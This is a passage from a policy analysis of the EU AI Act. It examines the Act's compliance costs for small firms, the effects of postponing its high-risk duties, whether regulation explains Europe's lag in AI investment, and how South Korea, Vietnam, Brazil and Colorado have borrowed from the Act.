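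The press often attributed these savings differently. Eunews (2025) reported that simpler technical documentation for smaller companies would save €225 million a year, but the Commission's document attributes only €2.5 million to that measure. Adding the €223 million for AI literacy gives about €225 million, which is probably where the number came from. Even the €2.5 million looks too high, because it assumes that 1,250 small mid-caps would benefit, and the document's percentages give only about 520.

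The other large item was the postponement, at €68 million to €204 million a year. Officials started from the 2021 estimate of €200 million to €600 million for compliance and checking, and assumed it would rise by 34% if companies had to comply without standards. The 34% came from a survey of companies that had promised, under the AI Pact, to follow parts of the Act early. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the other 40% gave no figure.

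The average is 34% only if those 40% are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57% and the saving is €113 million to €340 million. Neither result is reliable, because the survey had only 44 respondents and the published percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered this question.

### The price of not knowing

The survey was at least an attempt to estimate the cost of uncertainty. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the 2021 study made no such attempt. If the Commission's 34% figure is right, complying without standards would have cost the 20-person firm an extra €54,000 to €74,000.

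The Commission also asked companies what made the Act difficult. The table gives the results of three consultations the Commission ran in 2025.

| Who answered | Main difficulties |
|---|---|
| 44 AI Pact companies, almost half with more than 750 employees | Unclear requirements or lack of guidance (75%), late standards (53%) |
| 106 small and medium-sized firms | Not knowing which rules apply (30%), access to standards and guidance (18%), not knowing who supervises them (13%), lack of resources (12%) |
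| Companies that develop AI, in a public consultation | Lack of standards and guidance (62 replies), not knowing which rules apply (52 replies) |

None of these samples is representative, because companies with complaints are more likely to answer, and AI Pact members are likely to be better prepared than most. Still, unclear rules or missing standards and guidance ranked first in all three groups, and the small firms mentioned a lack of resources less than half as often as not knowing which rules apply. A company guessing what the Act requires on bias, for example, pays for unnecessary tests if its guess is too strict and may have to rebuild its product if its guess is too loose.

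A 2025 industry estimate is higher than the official ones. The Parliament Magazine cites a study by the German AI Association that put the annual cost at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents AI companies and based its study on interviews with AI providers. The certification cost does not apply to a hiring tool, but the €100,000 for staff is probably more realistic than the €62,400 in the Commission's study.

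### What the delay saves and wastes

A postponement saves more on running costs than on set-up. The 20-person firm would need about €125,000 for everything except its compliance specialist. It would still have to pay this, so paying 16 months later saves only about €8,000 at 5% interest. But it also permanently saves 16 months of the specialist's salary, or €83,000. If its tool qualifies for the exemption for existing systems, it may avoid all these costs.

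A firm that was ready for August 2026 has already spent the €125,000 and now employs a specialist for duties that do not yet apply. Some of that spending is still useful, because good records help the firm find faults and some customers will ask for them. The firm can already check its procedures against the quality management standard, but later standards may require a different method for its bias tests.

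Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice for most small firms, and their representatives have defended it. Petri Salminen, president of the small-business association SMEunited, said that small firms need clear rules and suitable tools before they start work on compliance (EUbusiness, *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness*, 2025). The delay lets them work in that order only if the standards arrive when expected. Several are not due until April 2027, so a firm that designs a new product this winter has to guess what they will require, much as it did a year ago.

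If most companies wait to comply, they will look for the same specialists and assessors at the same time. Renda and colleagues warned that high demand and too few notified bodies would push up prices in the early years.

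## Does regulation explain Europe's lag behind the United States and China?

Regulation probably explains only a small part of Europe's lag in AI, and the AI Act has so far contributed very little to it. American companies pulled ahead years before the Act existed, and its most expensive requirements have not yet taken effect. Older laws, especially the GDPR, reduced investment in some European start-ups and delayed some products.

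### Far behind in building AI, level in using it

Most figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The shares of computing power come from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the bank MUFG, which cites the research group Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
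| Change from 2024 | +160% | +32% | +7% |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 639 |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Share of advanced AI computing power, 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | Under 5% (EU only) |
| Organisations using AI, 2025 | 90% (North America) | 88% (with Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau) | 91% |

Except in the row on computing power, "Europe" includes countries outside the EU. The United Kingdom received $5.9 billion of the investment and released one of the two notable models. The EU received at most $15 billion, about a nineteenth of the American total, and its only notable model came from France. Epoch AI decides which models are notable based on their performance, citations and historical importance, but another count gives a similar result. In November 2026, *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed only one European model among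 the top 64 large language models.

Europe raised more private money for AI than China and had four times as many newly funded AI companies, yet China released fifteen times as many notable models. The private investment figures exclude Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and what large groups such as Alibaba spend on their own models. Companies in generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, received 15% of private AI investment in Europe, compared with 57% in the United States. Chinese models are also close to American ones in quality. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

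Estimates of computing power vary, but all put Europe far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces chips through customs records and finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects European AI data centres to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world already had 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so Europe's share is below 7% even with Norway and the UK included.

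Businesses in Europe use AI about as much as their rivals. The 91% in the table comes from a McKinsey survey, which probably overstates use everywhere. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure at the end of 2025 was a little under 20%, though its survey asks a different question and includes smaller firms. Europe's lag is therefore mainly in building large models and the data centres that run them.

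### The case against the rules

Critics of EU regulation usually make an argument with four steps:

1. Rules raise costs, and unclear rules make it hard to plan.
2. Investors and companies respond by spending less in Europe, launching products later or moving elsewhere.
3. Rivals without such rules pull ahead.
4. Europe loses the industry, and with it the influence over how the world uses AI.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, made a blunt version of this argument in early 2025. At an international AI summit he told the EU that it was "late to the race" because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

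Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a more careful version of the argument that regulation explains Europe's lag in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also warned of "complexity and risk of overlaps and inconsistencies" between the AI Act and the GDPR, as Pinsent Masons reported. For example, a company that trains a medical AI system on patient records has to satisfy both laws and may answer to a different authority under each. Draghi reported that nearly 30% of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

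A year later Draghi accepted that the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified the duties for general-purpose models. But he called for the EU to pause the rules for high-risk systems "until we better understand the drawbacks", Euronews reported. His reason was that legal uncertainty was slowing the use of AI and raising companies' costs (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*).

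Draghi's argument for a pause works better as a case for caution than as a way to learn about the rules' drawbacks, because a rule that doesn't apply produces no evidence about its effects. If nobody knows how large the costs are and the standards are missing, applying the rules anyway puts companies at risk.

Draghi also never claimed that the AI Act was the main problem. *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech* (Markeviciute, 2025) lists his other requests, including deeper reform of the GDPR, telecoms reform and public purchasing that favours European suppliers. Draghi's 2024 report put the EU's share of the world's venture capital funds at 5%, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China. It also treated high energy prices and a divided market as serious causes of Europe's lag.

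### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", rejects the idea that Europe must choose between rules and innovation. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that American companies owe their success to deeper features of the American system, which the EU has not managed to copy. She names four:

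- **A single large market.** An American start-up can sell to more than 330 million people in one language. A European one meets 24 official languages and 27 systems of tax, company and employment law.
- **Deep capital markets.** American pension funds and universities put large sums into venture capital, while Europeans keep more of their savings in banks, which rarely lend to companies with no profits and few assets.
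- **Forgiving insolvency law.** A failed American founder can usually clear personal debts within months. In Germany this took up to six years until a reform in 2020 cut it to three.
- **Talent from abroad.** Immigrants founded or co-founded many of the leading American AI companies.

Unlike digital regulation alone, these causes explain why Europe produced so few large internet companies in the 1990s and 2000s, when it had few special rules for them. They also fit the AI figures well. A company that trains a leading model must raise billions before it earns much, so thin capital markets hurt it more than they hurt a firm that sells hiring software.

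Bradford's case has two weak points. First, regulation may still contribute to the lag even if other causes matter, and the two can make each other worse. A start-up with little capital, for example, has more trouble paying a compliance specialist than a well-funded rival does. Second, some of those other causes, such as insolvency law and 27 sets of company law, are regulations too. The entrepreneur Olivier Coste and the economist Yann Coatanlem trace much of Europe's lag to the cost of laying off staff when a risky project fails. If they are right, regulation matters a great deal, but Europe would need to change its labour laws, and amending the AI Act would barely help.

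The United States' advantage in talent may also be shrinking. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Europe has so far gained little ground in AI models as a result, which suggests that talent matters less than money and computing power, or that its effects take longer to appear.

### A gap that opened before the Act

Europe had fallen behind in cloud computing, which provides most of the machines for AI, long before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. This suggests that the Act did not cause the lag. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has been stable since, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for a proposed law on cloud and AI infrastructure.

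The Commission traces the loss to an American head start. Amazon and Google were selling cloud services widely from about 2008, and in 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a $600 million contract. Steady income from such contracts helped the American providers expand, and they reached Europe just as demand there was growing. They could also outspend any local rival. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in one quarter of 2025, while the French provider OVHcloud invested €361 million in its full financial year.

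The rules the Commission lists among the causes concern building permits and electricity. Procedures for new data centres differ from country to country. In Dublin, a halt on new grid connections, prompted by fear of overload, has reportedly stalled €8–10 billion of investment. Mistral, which signed the "stop the clock" letter, has separately warned that a shortage of data centres could hold back AI in Europe. The Commission has a reason not to blame the AI Act, which is its own law, but the Act sets no rules for data centres.

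The investment gap between American and European companies widened in 2025 because a few American companies raised enormous sums, including $40 billion for OpenAI alone. Growth rates in the AI Index imply that American companies raised less than six times as much as European ones in 2024 and almost fourteen times as much in 2025. The Act began to apply that year, with the first bans taking effect in February and the duties for general-purpose models in August. But the United States pulled away from China at nearly the same speed, from about 12 times China's private investment to 23 times, and European investment still rose.

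Other rich countries without an AI Act are a better comparison than the United States. The UK left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act. It attracts more AI investment than France or Germany, but the American total is 48 times the UK's. Japan had no national AI law until 2025. Its economy is nearly as large as Germany's, yet it attracted $1.1 billion in AI investment in 2025, less than a third of Germany's $3.9 billion. Being outside the Act may help the UK a little, though London's financial markets and the English language could also explain its lead over France and Germany. Neither the UK nor Japan comes close to the American level of investment.

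Companies can react to a law before it applies, so the Act's timing doesn't fully rule it out as a cause of Europe's lag. In late 2022 appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the draft Act. Half expected it to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Eleven of the 15 venture capital funds in the survey expected it to make European start-ups less competitive. These answers are intentions and fears from a group with an interest in lighter rules, and nobody has shown that the start-ups went on to abandon AI or leave. At least one large investor, ASML, was undeterred and led a €1.7 billion funding round for Mistral in September 2025, a month after Mistral's duties under the Act began.

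The high-risk duties could still do harm that current figures do not show. They would affect makers of hiring, credit and medical software, who need far less money than a company like Mistral and may never appear in a count of notable models. The figures also do not count founders who avoid the duties by building something else, such as a video game instead of a recruitment tool.

### What the GDPR did to European companies

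The GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act. Like the AI Act, it covers the whole EU, carries fines based on worldwide turnover and burdens small firms more than large ones. Because it took effect on a single day, 25 May 2018, economists could compare companies before and after.

In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU technology companies with investment in similar companies in the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6%. Comparing the two removes influences that affected both places, such as a worldwide change in interest rates. But the first results covered only a few months after the law took effect, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply it.

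Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the greater loss is the new apps that were never released, because nobody can tell in advance which of them would have become popular. However, the Play Store is a global market, so the researchers had no group of apps unaffected by the GDPR for comparison. Some of the fall could have other causes, such as Google's removal of low-quality apps.

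Mert Demirer and colleagues measured the GDPR's effect on companies' use of data in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms. The researchers calculated that companies behaved as if the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive, a figure that Draghi often cites. This is probably the most reliable of the three studies, because it records what companies did over several years. Its results are also the hardest to classify as damage, because part of the GDPR's purpose was to stop companies from keeping personal data they did not need.

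The AI Act is likely to have similar effects. Like the GDPR, it imposes vague duties that companies struggle with, and the GDPR itself applies directly to AI, since many developers train their models on personal data.

Other differences between the two laws suggest that the AI Act will have a smaller effect. The GDPR reached nearly every company with customers or staff, while the 2021 forecasts for the AI Act were based on the assumption that about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. The AI Act also largely exempts existing high-risk systems, although the GDPR applied to existing products from its first day. For the small group of companies that must comply, however, the AI Act may well cost more per product than the GDPR did.

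Even a very large effect on investment would leave most of the gap in place. Suppose the AI Act had reduced both the number and the size of AI deals in 2025 by as much as the GDPR study found. Together, the two reductions would have halved investment, so Europe would have attracted about $42 billion without the Act instead of $21 billion. The gap with the United States would then have been $244 billion instead of $265 billion, or 8% smaller. This rough calculation covers only one year, so it leaves out the growth lost over time when companies are never founded. Still, an effect of this size is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap.

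### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed launches are the most visible drawback of regulation for ordinary Europeans. In several well-known cases, the company or a regulator linked the delay to a particular law.

| Product | First release or wider launch | EU launch | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | May 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's social network Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | Digital Markets Act |
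| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| OpenAI's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | Not stated |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not stated |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |

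The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, can require Apple, for example, to let rival products work with the iPhone's features. In autumn 2024, Europeans could use Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools, on a Mac but not on an iPhone. The AI Act treats both devices the same, but the Digital Markets Act covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's, which suggests that the Digital Markets Act, rather than the AI Act, explains the difference.

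OpenAI's two delays are harder to explain, but data protection law is a more likely reason than the AI Act. OpenAI also held back both products in the UK and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply but data protection law is similar to the EU's. Some commentators suspected the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, because the voice mode responds to a speaker's tone, but neither product was built for monitoring staff or pupils.

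Companies also have an interest in blaming a law they want to weaken. Ireland's data protection authority intervened over Bard and Meta's assistant, but no authority told Apple to withhold its AI tools. Apple decided that complying would take time or expose its customers to security risks, and the Commission disputed that the law required a delay.

Most of the waits lasted between one and five months, although Meta's assistant took a year and a half. A few months' wait is a nuisance for consumers, but it could matter more to a European software company whose American competitors can build on a new model first. None of the seven delays can be confidently traced to the AI Act, and all but the last began before any duty under it applied. The high-risk rules could change that by leading some foreign sellers of recruitment or medical software not to sell in the EU at all.

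### Rivals with rules of their own

China also has strict AI rules, contrary to the argument's third step, which assumes that Europe's rivals work without them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make sure that it respects "core socialist values". Before launch, most must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Under an official technical standard, they should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

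The Chinese rules are stricter in one respect, because a French company can put a new chatbot on the market without asking permission. They protect the state's control of information more than they protect individuals, and they don't cover models that companies develop only for their own use. But they do impose costs and uncertainty before a launch, yet Chinese developers still released 30 notable models in 2025. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although the draft excludes technology that is already public.

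The assumption is closer to the truth for the United States, which still has no general federal law on AI. American developers built their lead with few legal duties specific to AI. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and Stanford HAI describes the country as moving towards deregulation that year. But deregulation cannot explain much of the investment boom, because there was little federal AI regulation to remove.

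Individual states have filled part of the gap. California's law on the most capable models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far below the AI Act's 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies in California raised $218 billion in 2025, ten times the total for Europe. The law had not yet taken effect, but companies did not leave the state in large numbers after it passed in September 2025.

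Parts of the United States are ahead of the EU in regulating hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias in the past year. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool. In Illinois, a law in force since January 2026 requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and forbids uses that discriminate. Applicants in Chicago therefore already have a right to know about the software, while applicants in Paris must wait for that right until December 2027 at the earliest. Compliance in New York has been poor, though. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published bias audits for only 18.

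The main US federal step so far is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with the president on 29 September. The accord resembles the EU's code of practice but, unlike the code, is not backed by a law with fines.

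Congress is considering stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would be a tougher check before release than the AI Act imposes. For now, the United States remains the more lightly regulated market, mainly because its companies risk much smaller penalties.

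### Do trusted rules increase adoption?

Supporters of the AI Act answer critics by arguing that regulation can help innovation. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued in autumn 2026 that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, Uuk reports. This is plausible, because a hospital that cannot judge a diagnostic tool for itself may buy one that an independent body has tested, just as airlines buy certified engines. Clear rules can also help a small supplier win customers who would otherwise choose a better-known company.

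Surveys offer some support for the idea that regulation increases the use of AI by building trust. In 2025 KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI, and 70% said it needs regulation. But the same survey found more trust in AI in emerging economies (57%) than advanced ones (39%), although many emerging economies have fewer rules. People may want regulation because they distrust AI, but not use AI more once it is regulated.

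Adoption figures do not show whether regulation explains Europe's lag. According to the McKinsey survey, the share of European organisations using AI rose by 11 percentage points in 2025, faster than in North America. This is evidence against the claim that the Act stopped companies from using AI in its first year, but not evidence that the Act encouraged them, because the share in China rose by 13 points.

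Business use of AI varies far more within the EU than between the EU and the United States. Eurostat found that 42% of Danish businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both countries. Company size, digital skills and the mix of industries must explain most of that gap. Businesses that had considered AI but not used it most often cited a lack of expertise. Many also cited unclear legal consequences and worries about data protection, which fits both Draghi's complaint about uncertainty and Virkkunen's point about trust.

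The AI Act's expected benefit to trust has mostly yet to appear. A certificate gives buyers confidence only if someone competent has checked the product against a clear standard. Most of the standards for high-risk AI are unfinished, and the EU has postponed the duties, so no one can yet test whether those duties increase adoption. A rushed start could have been worse for trust than the delay, because buyers who found one certificate worthless would be less likely to trust later ones.

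### What Europe stands to lose

The critics' conclusion that Europe loses its industry and influence is only partly right. Europe is strong in the machines that make AI chips. In September 2026 Dutch machinery output was 43% higher than a year earlier, largely because of ASML, according to a column in The Straits Times. ASML built its position over decades, and demand from American and Asian chipmakers sustains it. The same column compares the idea of Europe catching up by building its own frontier model, at a cost of roughly €800 billion over three years, to an amateur runner's dream of the Olympics.

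Europe is a weaker regulator because it has few large AI developers. The EU can still regulate OpenAI and Google, which must follow its law to sell to Europeans. But the experts, the computers and most of the evidence are in the United States, so the AI Office depends on foreign companies for information and has trouble recruiting people who know how the largest models work.

The lag also affects how firmly the EU applies the Act. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. It also reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so could hurt the economy if other countries did not follow. So far, the evidence that the lag has weakened the Act is stronger than the evidence that the Act has caused the lag. Postponing the high-risk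 duties may have given small software firms some relief, but it did nothing about venture capital, electricity grids or the 27 systems of company law.

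## Are other countries and companies still following the EU's rules?

Some governments still borrow from the AI Act, but few have copied its penalties. South Korea and Vietnam brought risk-based AI laws into force in early 2026. A similar bill has stalled in Brazil, and Colorado repealed its AI law before it took effect. Companies have had little to copy because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun.

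The EU had hoped the Act would have more influence abroad. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the Act's role in global standard-setting, quotes the Council's 2024 claim that the law "can set a global standard".

### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

Bradford's theory explains why a company might apply EU rules to customers outside the EU when no law there requires it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of the theory to the draft AI Act. It has five conditions:

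- **A large market.** The company would lose too much by leaving the EU, which Siegmann and Anderljung put at 15% or more of the world market for AI.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the means to punish companies that break them.
- **Strict rules.** EU rules are stricter than other countries' on at least some points. Otherwise a company that already complies elsewhere has nothing to change.
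- **Customers who cannot easily move.** An investor can shift money abroad to escape a rule, but a retail chain that needs staff for a shop in Lyon has to recruit them under EU law.
- **Products that are costly to split by region.** One version for the whole world is cheaper than a European version and a separate one for everybody else.

The last condition depends on whether selling the EU version everywhere costs a company less than maintaining a separate one. Suppose the seller of a CV-ranking tool would lose €150,000 a year in American sales by offering the EU version there, and would spend another €50,000 running its extra safeguards. The company will sell the EU version in both places if a separate American version costs €300,000 a year to maintain, but it will sell two versions if the American one costs only €100,000.

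The cost of offering separate EU and American versions of a product depends mainly on how early in development they diverge. A company can switch off a notice to applicants for American users in an afternoon, but if it trains a ranking model on different data for each market, it must also test and maintain each model separately.

### What delay and weak enforcement damage

The postponement does the most harm to the EU's regulatory capacity and hardly affects the size of its market or customers' ability to move. Siegmann and Anderljung counted regulatory capacity among the EU's strengths, and warned that without enforcement, companies could ignore the rules even inside the EU, leaving no compliant product to sell elsewhere. Late standards and missing national authorities are both failures of regulatory capacity.

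The Act is also less strict in practice, at least for now. Its requirements for hiring software are demanding but still a year away, while New York City already requires bias audits. According to a commentary on longform.social, other regulatory templates now exist, some lighter than the AI Act and some stricter, which gives companies less reason to apply the EU's version abroad.

The delay also affects whether companies sell one version of a product everywhere or a separate one in the EU, because a company that hasn't built a version that complies with the EU's rules can't offer it to Americans. The exemption for existing systems could mean that some products never get a compliant version.

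None of this applies to the rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect on time. Their main weakness is that the AI Office has not yet shown what happens to a company that breaks them.

### The predictions of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung identified four ways other governments might come to copy EU rules. A government may think the EU's law is a good blueprint. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same duties to apply to their local rivals. Or the EU may use trade and market access as leverage.

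Forecasts based on the Commission's 2021 draft were that both companies and governments outside the EU would follow parts of the Act. That draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which the forecasts called foundation models.

| Prediction in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will probably sell EU-compliant medical devices, toys and machinery elsewhere | Too early to judge, because the duties start in August 2028 and no longer reach machinery directly |
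| Companies may do the same with software for hiring and managing workers | Too early to judge, because the duties start in December 2027 |
| Some developers of foundation models will probably apply EU requirements worldwide | Partly visible, but hard to separate from companies' own policies and American state laws |
| Some companies will label AI content everywhere | Plausible, but the EU's duties are only months old and several Asian countries require labels too |
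| Smaller countries that trade with the EU will copy parts of the Act | Right for South Korea and Vietnam |
| The US government is unlikely to copy the Act, but some states might | Right so far, although Colorado has since repealed its act |

The predictions about governments have been more accurate than those about companies, mostly because a parliament can copy a law before it applies. Siegmann and Anderljung thought copying was most likely in countries without large AI companies to oppose it. Vietnam fits that description. South Korea, which has large technology companies, copied the Act's structure but weakened the penalties.

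They also considered a "Washington effect", the spread of strict American rules, and correctly thought it unlikely. Their framework was less useful for understanding foreign pressure on the EU. They dismissed trade leverage as a way to spread the AI Act, but the United States has since used it to press the EU for looser rules. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on more digital reforms, according to *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the Washington think tank CEPA.

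### Four foreign laws compared with the Act

The table compares the rules for high-risk systems or their nearest equivalent.

| Law | Categories | Main duties | Penalties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned, high, limited and minimal risk | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, assessment before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
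| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, generative AI and high-performance models | Risk management, explanations, documentation, human oversight | Up to 30 million won (about $20,400) | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines deferred |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Banned acts; high, medium and low risk | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, assessment before use | Administrative or criminal penalties, and compensation | In force since 1 March 2026, with extra time for existing systems |
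| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Excessive risk (banned) and high risk | Impact assessment, documentation, human oversight | Up to R$50 million or 2% of revenue | Passed by the Senate, still in the lower house |
| Colorado's replacement act | None; covers "consequential decisions" about people | Documentation, notice, explanations, human review | Up to $20,000 per violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |

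### South Korea: the structure without the fines

Eichen argues in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that South Korea's law follows the EU's and Colorado's. The South Korean law has three sets of duties, covering transparency, the safety of the most capable models, and "high-impact" systems. One system can fall under more than one set, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Unlike the EU, South Korea did not ban any uses of AI outright.

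The biggest difference is in the penalties. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports that a company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to label AI-generated content. The EU's maximum for the same kind of breach is €15 million, roughly 800 times as high. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company can also be fined for refusing an inspection, disobeying a corrective order or failing to appoint a representative in the country. The requirement to appoint a representative applies to large foreign providers, such as those with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million).

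Even these fines are on hold for a grace period of at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration. The science ministry will also put off most investigations during that time, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

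Faced with the same problem, the EU postponed the duties, while South Korea kept its start date and postponed the penalties. A Korean seller of high-impact AI already has a legal duty, and it can use a government help desk and official guidance on which systems count as high-impact. The EU's equivalent guidelines were still a draft in June 2026. But a company that cares only about penalties has little reason to act in either place.

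### Vietnam: a closer copy with different aims

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* on 10 December 2025. In *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, the law firm Rajah & Tann considers many of the law's concepts "lifted" from the AI Act. The law's text supports this view. It defines providers and deployers much as the EU does, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems and makes providers mark artificial images, audio and video in a machine-readable way.

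The Vietnamese law is stricter in a few respects. Providers must notify the science ministry of every medium-risk or high-risk system before it is used. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone used it properly, the deployer must normally compensate the victim. The deployer may then recover the money from the provider if their contract allows it. The AI Act contains no such right to compensation.

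Vietnam also treats existing AI systems more strictly than the EU does. These systems have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to a summary of the law on the legal site LuatVietnam. The last must comply by September 2027, whereas a hiring tool already on sale in the EU can stay exempt indefinitely.

But Vietnam's law leaves out much of what the AI Act does to protect individuals. It bans exploiting children or disabled people, but does not single out social scoring or emotion recognition at work. It also bans spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, and a system can be high-risk because it threatens "national interests". The prime minister decides which systems go on the high-risk list, so the law's effect will depend heavily on the government. The law still counts as a success for the Brussels effect, but it adopts more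 of the EU's procedures than of its ideas about rights.

### Brazil: two years in the lower house

Brazil's bill was the most prominent attempt to follow the EU in Latin America. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes it as modelled on the AI Act. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. It would ban systems with "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. FairNow, which sells compliance software, lists the proposed fines in *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*.

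Senators softened the bill before voting on it. The senator in charge removed protections for workers, including rules on mass layoffs, at the request of the national industry confederation, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The Senate's version also left social media algorithms off the high-risk list.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies then planned to vote on the AI bill on 27 May 2026 but missed that date (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*,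 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The bill also has a constitutional problem, because only Brazil's executive can propose new administrative bodies. In December 2025 the government therefore sent Congress a second bill to create the enforcement system. Congress must combine the two, and if the Chamber makes significant changes, the Senate must vote again (Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*). Brazil has run into a version of the EU's difficulty with national authorities, but before its AI law has passed.

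### Colorado: a narrower law that starts sooner

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Like the EU's, it had a category of "high-risk" systems, which covered areas such as employment, education and lending. Companies would have had to take care to prevent discrimination, assess the effects of their systems every year and run a risk management programme.

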